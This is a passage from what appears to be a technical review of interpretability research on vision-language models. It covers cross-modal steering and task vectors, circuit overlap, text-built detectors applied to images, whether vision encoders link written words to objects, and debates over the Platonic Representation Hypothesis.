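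| PaliGemma 2 10B | Counting | 63.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Idefics3 8B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Steering only the image positions never raised the number of correct answers by more than five out of 150. Most of the improvement on spatial relations came from steering text positions, so the vector may mainly help the model interpret the question. On five other datasets, steering raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt. The main comparison was with prompts, though, and a random vector might also help if its layer and strength were chosen through the same search. A vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations, so at least part of the effect isn't specific to the concept.

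Concept vectors calculated from images can also change the text a model generates. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) calculated concept vectors from 100 pairs of images with and without a concept and added them while the model generated text. At the best layer, six models mentioned the concept in an average of 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

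Those vectors come from the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. A "cat" vector from that position might represent the upcoming word "cat" more than a cat in the prompt, much like the "say smile" feature in Claude.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in both directions, in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each use the same weights to generate text and images one token at a time. For each of eight concepts, they calculated one vector from 100 pairs of short sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They then added the text vector to image tokens and the image vector to text tokens as the model generated them.

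A language model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. The team summarised these judgements over a range of steering strengths to give each vector a score. Recovery is the transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector from the same modality as the output, so a recovery of 1 means that the two vectors worked equally well. The table gives averages over the three models and three ranges of layers.

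| Concept | Text vector applied to images | Image vector applied to text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old or young | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The values above 1 are less impressive than they look because, in Emu3.5 and Liquid, even vectors from images steered images poorly, so the text vectors had a low baseline to beat. UniAR is a fairer test, and in its middle layers transferred vectors recovered an average of 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text. The transferred vectors also needed larger strengths, and the team compared each vector over its own usable range rather than at equal strength.

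The paper doesn't report a comparison with random features, but the vectors for "left" and "right" serve as a rough control. They had the same length as the other vectors and were tested over the same range of strengths, yet they almost never changed the output as intended, so disturbing the model isn't enough to pass the test.

Some vectors had effects that did not appear in the training pairs. A UniAR vector for formal language, taken from pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go", gave people in images more formal clothes. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts that mentioned blur and expressed confusion. These examples suggest that the model links quite abstract properties across text and images, but the authors selected them for discussion. At least one vector, for camera angle, worked well on images but hardly affected text.

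This evidence concerns what the models produce. A direction that makes a model draw a happy face may not be the one it uses to recognise a happy face in a photograph.

### One task in words and in pictures

Some shared directions represent what the model should do with an input. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave models five written examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens" for naming capitals. The activation vector just before the next answer represents the task, so they copied it into the same position in a picture-only prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks. LLaVA 1.5 can't use picture examples.

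| Model | Written examples placed in the prompt | Vector from picture examples | Vector from written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18% | – | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 31% | 51% |

Without any examples, accuracy was at most 1%, and always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. Vectors from the original language models, before they were trained on images, worked slightly better still, scoring 37% for LLaVA and 52% for Idefics2. This fits the translation view, since a task learned entirely from text can control what a model does with a picture. But the vector represents a task, "name the capital", rather than a concept such as "Greece", and the team pasted it into a text position. In the same layers, the activations for the examples still clustered by modality.

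*Same Task, Different Circuits* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It uses matching text and image versions of five tasks, including counting objects and recalling facts about landmarks. For each version, it estimates how much every attention head and neuron affects the answer in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. It then searches for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance when the activations of all other components are replaced with those from a different prompt.

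On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. After correction for chance, the overlap was almost zero among components that processed the picture or the text that replaced it, 12% among those that processed the question and 38% among those at the last position.

The team then swapped components between the text and image circuits. Swapping those that process the question or the answer had little effect. Swapping those that process the picture or its text version was no better than using random components.

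A model can represent the two versions of a task alike in places even when their circuits overlap little, because different neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream, with the same effect on later layers. Steering experiments test that direction rather than count the components that circuit comparisons count, so the results of Zeng and Luo are compatible with mostly separate circuits, especially since Luo and colleagues pasted their vectors into the final positions, where the circuits are most alike.

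The same paper offers evidence that this convergence comes too late to be fully useful. Activations at image positions gradually grew more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly after the model had passed their information on. When the researchers copied these later activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again, accuracy on image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap between the image and text versions. Doing the same with text usually helped less, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

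Learning from pictures doesn't necessarily help a model with text. In *A failure of Imagination* (2026), models had to count shapes described in code. The language models inside Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral were not significantly better at this than versions that had never received images. Their activations for the code were also no more similar to a vision encoder's representation of the finished drawing. These models may have features that respond to both pictures and drawings written as code, but they don't seem to use what they learned from pictures to solve this task.

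### Using a text-built detector on pictures

A developer might build a detector from text and use it on images, perhaps because labelled sentences are easier to collect than labelled pictures. A simple detector calculates $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the concept's direction in text, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. Successful steering doesn't guarantee that the detector will work on images, because steering depends on what the model does with an added vector, while detection depends on where real pictures fall along that direction.

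In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for the same concept were close to perpendicular for every concept except colour, but many of them still steered the other modality. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosine between the two vectors was between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts and about zero for size, distance and left or right. Detectors built from text and applied to images would therefore have some signal for five concepts and almost none for the other three.

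The modality gap can also make the detector mislabel images. Zeng and colleagues compared average activations in UniAR and found that happy images were over ten times as far from happy sentences as from sad images. Suppose that happy sentences score 5 on average and sad ones −5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a threshold of 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector classifies about 98% of sentences correctly. Suppose also that happy and sad images are as far apart as the sentences, but in a direction whose cosine with $w$ is 0.47, the value in UniAR. Their average scores then differ by 4.7 instead of 10. If the gap also raises all image scores by 4, happy images average 6.35 and sad ones 1.65, so the detector labels most sad images as happy.

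Subtracting the average score of a balanced set of images corrects the shift, and the images don't need labels. The two groups' average scores become 2.35 and −2.35, and accuracy is about 83% if the spread is the same as for text. The groups are still closer together than they are for text, so a detector that is excellent on text may be only moderately good on pictures.

Fewer studies report transfer rates for detectors than for steering. Gan, Luo and Zeng and their colleagues all measured changes in output, not how often a detector whose threshold was set on text recognises its concept in photographs. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adjusts an image until its activations resemble those for a word such as "Jupiter", then checks whether a different model recognises Jupiter in the result. This can show that a text direction contains visual information, but for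 a detector to work, ordinary photographs of Jupiter must also score highly.

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) applies the idea to detecting harmful prompts. It finds a layer where matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, have more similar activations than mismatched ones, and trains a classifier on that layer. This is a sensible way to choose the layer, but the position matters too. The circuit results suggest that a detector built from text should work better at the question or the last position than at the image positions. But activations at the question and last positions may contain only the information the model needs for its answer, so if someone asks about the colour of a sofa, the detector could miss a hidden camera on the shelf behind it.

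## Whether language supervision is needed: evidence from vision encoders

Goh and colleagues attributed CLIP's multimodal neurons to its training on captions, an idea they called inverse grounding. If they are right, an encoder trained only on pictures shouldn't link the written word "horse" to photographs of horses. In this section, the vision encoders receive all words as images of rendered text.

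Researchers usually test whether language supervision is needed by comparing CLIP with two types of encoder that learn without captions or labels. DINO models learn to produce matching vectors for altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The training pictures for both types can still contain a lot of writing, because pictures from the web often show signs, packaging or documents.

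### The dispute over CLIP

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP links written words to what they name when only its vision encoder is used. CLIP normally classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the text encoder's vectors for the class names. The team instead rendered each name as an image, passed it through the vision encoder, and found the name whose vector was closest to each photograph's. The right name came first for 15.6% of photographs of places, with 365 names to choose from, and for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 names. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%, while using the text encoder gave 37.3% and 56.7%. The vision encoder therefore does make this link, but much less reliably than CLIP links photographs to captions, the task it was trained on.

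CLIP can also read meaningless strings. When the team tested whether it could match an image of a string to the same string in text tokens, it picked the right one out of 20,000 for 76% of real words and 62% of random letter sequences. The team then looked for the directions CLIP uses for spelling. Keeping only 64 dimensions of the 512-dimensional image vector raised accuracy at reading real words to 92% but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 0.2%. A different projection, with 256 dimensions, cut reading accuracy to 1.4% and left ImageNet accuracy at 50%. Spelling and objects therefore occupy largely separate directions, which is consistent with the separate attention heads for text that Hufe and colleagues found. Testing photographs and rendered names in each projection would show whether the link between them depends on the spelling directions.

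Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language-biased image classification* that CLIP's vision encoder doesn't represent written words and pictures in a shared way. They printed 150 words over 274 pictures and checked whether CLIP's label changed. When the printed word was one of the possible answers, the label changed in 93% of cases for broad categories such as "animal" and 74% for specific ones such as "dog". In people, a printed word interferes more with naming a picture when the two are related in meaning. But the words that changed CLIP's label were no closer in meaning to the picture than the words that didn't, and no closer in spelling to the picture's original label.

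This result is weaker evidence against sharing than it seems. Suppose that the encoder did use shared directions, and let $y_o$ and $y_w$ be vectors of length 1 for the object's label and the printed word's label, with cosine $\rho$ between them. A picture of the object gives $y_o$, and printing the word on it adds $k\,y_w$. The two labels then score

$$(y_o + k\,y_w)\cdot y_o = 1 + k\rho \qquad\qquad (y_o + k\,y_w)\cdot y_w = \rho + k$$

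The printed word's label scores higher than the object's label by $(k-1)(1-\rho)$, which is positive whenever $k$ is greater than 1, however closely the word is related to the object. A related word raises the scores of both labels. Real vectors are messier, but a model with fully shared meanings could produce the pattern that Lemesle and colleagues observed.

Printing "animal" on every picture also made the pictures' vectors more alike but otherwise preserved the pattern of similarities between them. This result is ambiguous for a similar reason. If the word shifts every picture's vector in the same direction, most of the pattern will survive whether or not pictures of animals share that direction.

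Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, give spelling a larger role. They compared pairs of words that mean the same but look different with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Models distinguished meanings better in later layers, but mostly because they got better at telling similar spellings apart. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block of layers. They report that fine-tuning this block alone makes a model more robust to typographic attacks, which suggests that the block matters for how the model uses written words.

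### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP could learn to read without learning what any word means. If a photograph of a book cover has the book's title as its caption, the encoder can match the two by recognising the letters. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call captions that repeat text from the picture "parrot captions". They ran text-recognition software on the nearly 2 billion pictures in LAION-2B, a popular training set for CLIP-type models. About 55% of the pictures contained text, and for 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words, so about a third of the whole collection has parrot captions.

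LAION's builders used CLIP to filter this collection, discarding picture-caption pairs with low similarity. Painting over the text in pictures reduced their average similarity to their captions from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed areas reduced it only to 0.326. The filter was therefore more likely to keep pictures whose captions repeat the text in them.

The team then trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million image-caption pairs. One selection contained only pictures that had text in them, with captions that repeated none of that text. The ResNet trained on it classified 19.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the 20.4% for one trained on a random selection. Accuracy was only 1.2% for a ResNet trained on pairs in which every word of the caption appeared in the picture. Models trained on parrot captions became good at spotting text but learned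 very little about objects.

A larger model, trained on 100 million pairs after pictures with detectable text were removed, reached 52.6% on ImageNet but was much worse at reading. Its average similarity between an image of a word and the same word as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. So an encoder doesn't learn to read well from captions unless the pictures also contain writing.

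Captions could still link words to things indirectly. If "horse" appears in captions for photographs of horses and for pictures that contain the word, training pulls both kinds of picture towards the same caption. But the pictures don't have to end up close to each other. A cosine similarity of 0.33, typical of matching image-caption pairs in LAION, corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees. A photograph and a rendered word could both be that close to the caption and be as much as 142 degrees apart.

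Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, followed this process during training. They prepared 3,000 sets, each with a caption, a matching picture and an image of the caption as rendered text. CLIP's ability to match rendered captions to the same captions in text tokens appeared abruptly, after about 200 million training samples, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 70%. Its ability to match rendered captions to the pictures they describe developed later and more slowly, with accuracy reaching only about 10% after more than a billion samples, or 20% in a larger model. Park and colleagues suggest that this ability lags because contrastive training compares images with text and never directly compares one image with another. Still, 10% is far above the 0.03% expected by chance, so CLIP does learn the indirect link between rendered captions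 and pictures.

### Training a classifier on photographs and testing it on words

The studies so far examined CLIP-type models and can't show whether captions are necessary. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared a CLIP model, a DINO model and an MAE model, all vision transformers with about 1 billion parameters. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) had trained the DINO and MAE models for *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using pictures from the data behind MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. (This is a different paper from the study of LLaVA's image vectors by Fan and colleagues discussed earlier.)

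The main test used 143 kinds of object, with 50 photographs of each and images of its name in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds. At each layer, the team trained a linear classifier to identify the objects from the photographs' vectors, then tested it on the vectors of the rendered names. It also did the reverse and averaged the two results. A classifier trained on photographs of horses can recognise the word "horse" only if the word's vector has something in common with the photographs' vectors. For comparison, the team also trained and tested classifiers on photographs alone and on words alone.

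Because their tests had different numbers of possible answers, the researchers converted accuracy into the share of the possible improvement over guessing:

$$\text{PAG} = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{100 - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy expected by chance. An accuracy of 50% gives a score of about 0.50 with 143 categories but only 0.33 with four.

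In CLIP, accuracy for photographs began to rise steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and accuracy for words at about 60%. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only after about 90%. In DINO and MAE, the classifiers for photographs alone and for words alone did well by 60% to 70% of the depth, but transfer stayed near chance in every layer. The pattern was the same with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An encoder can therefore recognise a horse and the word "horse" in different fonts without linking the two.

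A constant shift between the vectors of rendered words and those of photographs could cause the classifier to make errors, as it did with the text-built detector in the previous section, so a score near chance doesn't prove that the two sets of vectors have nothing in common. DINO and MAE also stayed near chance when words were matched to photographs by cosine similarity, without training a classifier. This makes a constant shift less likely to be the whole explanation, though a shift can distort cosine rankings too. Subtracting the average vector of each kind of image before both tests would be a better check.

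Captions might not be the only important difference between the models. Fan and colleagues list 12.8 billion training samples for another MetaCLIP model, while their 1-billion-parameter DINO trained on 2 billion. If the CLIP model in the comparison trained on a similar number to the other MetaCLIP model, it had far more training samples than DINO as well as captions.

The tests also use a layer's whole vector rather than individual units. A few neurons in DINO could respond to both horses and the word "horse" without having much effect on a classifier. Nobody seems to have searched these encoders for such neurons the way Goh and colleagues searched CLIP.

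### What the encoders represent about words

To find out what else changes near the end of CLIP, Karki and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of rendered words. The simplest were which letters a word contains and how long it is. Because longer words take up more space, the researchers subtracted from the length score the score that a classifier achieved on blank rectangles of the same width. For grammar, the classifiers had to distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For meaning, they had to sort words into ten categories, such as fruit and furniture, and distinguish concrete words from abstract ones of the same length.

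In CLIP, information about letters appeared early, grammar peaked in the middle layers, and meaning became clear only at about 90% of the depth, where transfer to photographs also began. DINO and MAE represented letters well but contained little information about grammar and almost none about meaning. Meaning and transfer appear at the same depth in CLIP, which suggests a link but doesn't show that one depends on the other, because a classifier can find information in a layer that the network never uses.

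The researchers also tested phrases about number, size and position, using composite pictures of fruit. In its last layers, CLIP matched phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana" to pictures more often than chance. It did best on number and worst on position. The researchers take this as evidence that the link extends beyond the names of objects, but a model could beat chance on the number phrases by recognising the fruit alone. With 20 fruits and up to four of each, random guessing would be right 1 time in 80, while a model that recognised the fruit and guessed the number would be right 1 time in 4.

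The position test also treats "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple" as separate labels, although they describe the same picture. If only the exact label counts as correct, even a perfect model would score about 50%, which may partly explain why position looked hardest.

### "Horse" and "house"

To test the spelling explanation directly, Karki and colleagues paired 90 object names with unrelated words that differ by a single letter, such as "horse" and "house" or "goose" and "noose". For each photograph, they measured how much closer it was to the right word:

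$$\text{gap} = \cos(p, w) - \cos(p, w')$$

Here $p$ is the photograph's vector, $w$ is the vector of the rendered name, and $w'$ is the vector of the lookalike word. If an encoder represented words only by their appearance, "horse" and "house" would be about equally close to a photograph of a horse.

The team found this in the early and middle layers of all three models. In CLIP's deepest layers, both similarities dropped, but the one to the lookalike dropped more, which left a growing gap in favour of the right word. In DINO and MAE, the two similarities stayed close throughout.

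CLIP's late layers must contain some link between the particular word and the things it names to produce this gap. Getting better at telling spellings apart would separate "horse" from "house", but that alone wouldn't make "horse" the one closer to horses. This is consistent with the main finding of Wang and Ma, who also found clear differences in meaning only at the end of the network. Both results suggest that spelling dominates for most of the network's depth and meaning appears late.

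The control doesn't rule out a memorised association between one exact string and certain pictures. An encoder could place "sofa" near photographs of sofas but "couch" somewhere else. Adding synonyms to the 90 pairs would help distinguish this from a more general understanding of words. The distinction matters less for whether multimodal features exist, since a memorised association is enough to make a unit respond to both the word and the picture.

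### Larger encoders without captions

The comparison at 1 billion parameters suggests that captions are necessary. Karki and colleagues complicate this conclusion by repeating their tests on DINO models with 300 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which Fan and colleagues had also trained without captions.

The two smaller models were trained on the same 2 billion pictures, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The larger of the two represented letters and word length better, but transfer between words and photographs hardly changed, and neither model represented meaning much better than chance. In both, word recognition declined in the last layers.

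Unlike the smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter model still recognised words well in its last layers. It was also the first DINO model with clear transfer to photographs, again only in deep layers. As in CLIP, its ability to match words and photographs by cosine similarity rose sharply near the final layer. It represented the meanings of words much better than the smaller models did, and it more often preferred the right word to the lookalike. On the fruit phrases it did worse than CLIP but better than chance.

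An encoder can therefore learn to link written words to pictures without captions. It is less clear what made the difference, because the largest model also had more training. Karki and colleagues describe its training set as 8 billion images, compared with 2 billion for the others. According to Fan and colleagues, however, the collection contains 2 billion unique pictures, and they reached 8 billion by drawing more examples from it. The largest model therefore seems to have trained on the same pictures about four times, so its extra training added repetition but not variety.

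Fan and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on fewer examples, including one on 2 billion. Running the transfer test on that model would help separate the effect of size from that of longer training. Their results suggest that training length matters for text. As they increased the number of examples from 1 to 8 billion, performance on questions about text and charts kept improving, while other skills levelled off after 2 to 4 billion.

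### Pictures with more text in them

Training data can also make up for missing captions, at least for reading. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million pictures, but gave captions only to CLIP. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% and 66.4%). They then connected each encoder to a language model and asked it questions about pictures. CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0% on questions that required reading, but they scored about the same on most others. With a different language model, CLIP's lead on the reading questions shrank to 3.8 points, so part of the original gap depended on how well the language model could use the encoder's output.

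Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that captions help when the pictures are the same. Karki and colleagues credit it with showing that text-rich data explains much of CLIP's advantage in reading, but the experiment didn't vary how much text the pictures contained.

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of text in the training pictures. They used an existing vision-language model to select either all pictures containing text (50.3% of the collection) or only pictures of charts, tables and documents (1.3%). They then trained a DINO model with 2 billion parameters on each selection, for 2 billion examples each. The table shows average scores on four tests with questions about text and charts, and the results of Karki and colleagues' later tests of the same DINO models for transfer.

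| Encoder, 2 billion parameters | Training pictures | Questions about text and charts | Transfer between words and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 36.1 | Not tested at this size |
| DINO | All | 26.8 | Little |
| DINO | Any text | 33.2 | Modest improvement |
| DINO | Charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | Modest improvement |

The DINO model trained on charts and documents did better than CLIP without using captions, so captions aren't necessary for reading at this level. But the system as a whole still had plenty of help from language. A model trained with language had selected its training images, and Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the attached language model on questions and answers about images.

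Training on more pictures containing text made DINO much better at reading words but only slightly better at linking them to objects. Its word recognition no longer declined in the last layers, but the model remained far behind CLIP and the largest DINO at making that link. This may be because documents and charts contain many words but few of the things those words name. The strictest selection also had only about 26 million pictures, so the model trained on each one roughly 77 times. Photographs of labelled objects, such as tins of peas or zoo animals beside their signs, might strengthen the link more, but neither selection targeted them.

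### Word meanings from pictures alone

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that encoders can learn word meanings without captions, in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They studied DINOv3, a newer family of models trained only on images. From the vector of each rendered word, they subtracted the vector of a matched control image, which should remove much of what the word's vector represents about images of text in general. They then checked whether words with related meanings had neighbouring vectors, while controlling for similar spelling.

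In the two largest models, they were. Brand names from the same industry grouped together, and so did nouns from the same area of meaning. The step from a country to its capital was also similar for different countries, as it is in word embeddings trained on text:

$$v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{France}} \approx v_{\text{Rome}} - v_{\text{Italy}}$$

Gjølbye and colleagues also trained several vision models to align their vectors with those of a text or speech encoder. This strengthened the arrangement of words by meaning in one of the two large DINOv3 models but barely changed it in the other models they trained. Adding language afterwards evidently doesn't produce this arrangement in every encoder.

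An encoder could group written words by meaning without linking them to pictures, placing "horse" near "donkey" but both far from any photograph of an animal. Still, the grouping and the link could develop in similar ways. DINO training rewards similar vectors for different crops of the same picture. If one crop of a map contains "France" and another contains "Paris", training pulls the vectors for the two words together. If one crop of a picture of a tin contains the word "peas" and another shows the peas, training pulls the vector for the word towards the vector for the vegetable. Materzyńska and colleagues suggested that pictures of words next to the things they name could explain why CLIP confuses the two, and an encoder can be trained on the same pictures without captions.

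One could test this explanation by painting over the writing in pictures that also show the named object, while keeping the same words in other pictures. If the explanation is right, a large DINO model trained on the altered pictures should still recognise the word "horse" but no longer link it to horses.

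## Whether larger models share more between text and images

Of the DINO encoders trained on the full range of web pictures, only the largest, with 7 billion parameters, clearly linked written words to photographs. It had also trained for longer than the others, so its size may not be the reason. The same problem affects the broader claim that models in general share more between text and images as they grow. Larger models usually train on more data, and their extra layers and longer vectors can raise some similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

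Most of the evidence for the claim that larger models share more between text and images comes from pairs of separate models, one trained on images and one on text. It shows whether the two models organize their representations similarly, not whether a single model has units that respond to both words and pictures.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the world that produced them.

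Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger models should become more alike. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world suit all of them. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. If it learns this perfectly, the inner product of their vectors is, up to a constant,

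$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the two occur together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are how often each occurs. If dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the fraction is $0.005/0.0001 = 50$, and the inner product is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. A model of photographs and a model of sentences would both arrive at 3.9, provided that each photograph and each sentence identifies the event completely.

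Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that two models may converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Counting common neighbours

The vectors of a vision model and a language model have different lengths and different coordinates, so there is no direct way to compare a picture's vector with its caption's. Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. They take $n$ captioned pictures. For each picture $i$, they find the $k$ other pictures with the closest vectors in the vision model, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$. For its caption, they find the $k$ other captions with the closest vectors in the language model, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

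$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

For a photograph of a lighthouse, with $k = 10$, the vision model's list might contain other towers, a chimney and some cliffs, and the language model's list might contain captions about harbours, ships and towers. If two of the ten captions belong to pictures on the vision model's list, the photograph's score is $2/10 = 0.2$. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

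The main experiment compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with vision models, and better vision models agreed more closely with language models. The highest scores were about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the 10 neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

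### The same test with millions of pictures

Two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours just because the collection is small. If it contains only a few cars, almost any sensible model will place those cars nearest to a picture of a car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement persists in larger collections, using DINOv2 for the pictures and the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA for the captions. With 10 neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

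A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,100 captioned pictures fall into 100 categories of 11, and that both models group them perfectly by category but order the members of each category in unrelated ways. In both models, the ten nearest neighbours of any item are the ten other members of its category, so the score is 1. With 1.1 million items in the same 100 categories, each category has 11,000 members. An item's ten nearest neighbours in each model are then an unrelated selection from the 10,999 other members of its category, and the expected score is only $10/10{,}999$, or about 0.0009. Comparing the 10,999 nearest neighbours instead would bring the score back to 1.

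Real models agree much less than this, but they follow the same pattern. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable across collection sizes. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment measured agreement about broad groups. The finding that better language models agree more with vision models also depends on the number of neighbours. With a million Wikipedia items, that trend disappeared with 10 neighbours and returned when the number was 1% of the collection.

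The 15 million items came from a different collection, LAION, but the score had already dropped a lot with a million items from Wikipedia. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a drop isn't inevitable.

Relative to chance, though, the agreement gets stronger as the number of items grows. With 1,024 items, a score of 0.135 is about 14 times what unrelated models would reach, and with 15 million, a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. The two models therefore still share something specific. Koepke and colleagues don't dispute this, but reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

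They also studied ImageNet photographs with long machine-written descriptions. For each pair of models, they measured the rank correlation between the two models' distances for all pairs of items. This correlation was about 0.82 to 0.95 between vision models, and between DINOv2 and the language models it reached 51% to 58% of that level. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, the correlation between pictures and text was 0.75, and adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. More detailed descriptions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

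Koepke and colleagues conclude that models of images and text agree on coarse categories but organise the fine detail differently. Some of their figures make this contrast less clear, because when correlations are compared with those between vision models, agreement about the order within a class is not much worse than agreement about the classes themselves. Within a single ImageNet class, the correlation between pictures and text reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models. For the class averages, the figure was about 84%, from a correlation of 0.79 between pictures and text and at least 0.94 between vision models.

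Huh and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply, although Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's four authors, for openly discussing their disagreements. The original paper gives a partial answer by allowing for a limit set by the information that pictures and captions share. But the ImageNet results suggest that missing information isn't the whole explanation, because the gap remained after longer descriptions stopped helping.

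### How size can inflate a similarity score

Some measures of similarity rise with model size even for unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. One is the number of dimensions in the vectors. Several common measures compare all pairs of items at once, and the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to items.

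The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers will match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model give 384 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model give 1,920. The highest of 1,920 random scores tends to be higher than the highest of 384.

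To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and recalculate the highest score each time. They then find a threshold $c$ that few of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $T$ to

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

After this correction, the measures that compare all pairs no longer showed much convergence as models grew, but the nearest-neighbour score still did. The team concludes that larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

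In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they find the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then count the links that the two models' networks share. After the same correction, more capable models still shared more links.

The agreement weakened when they also required the common links to have similar lengths. They weight each common link by

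$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_1 - \log D_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical longer distances, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. At $\tau = 1$, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. At $\tau = 0.01$, their middle setting, even a difference of 5% reduces the weight to less than 0.01. The weaker agreement at this setting therefore shows that the distances aren't nearly identical, but they could still be roughly similar.

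### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original 1,024-item test with 55 language models, many of them released after the hypothesis. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and checked how well it predicted the newer models' scores. When they measured a model's ability with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or by how well it predicted text, the trend partly continued. When they used four tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, the line predicted the newer models' scores less well than the average of those scores did. The scores had levelled off, and larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

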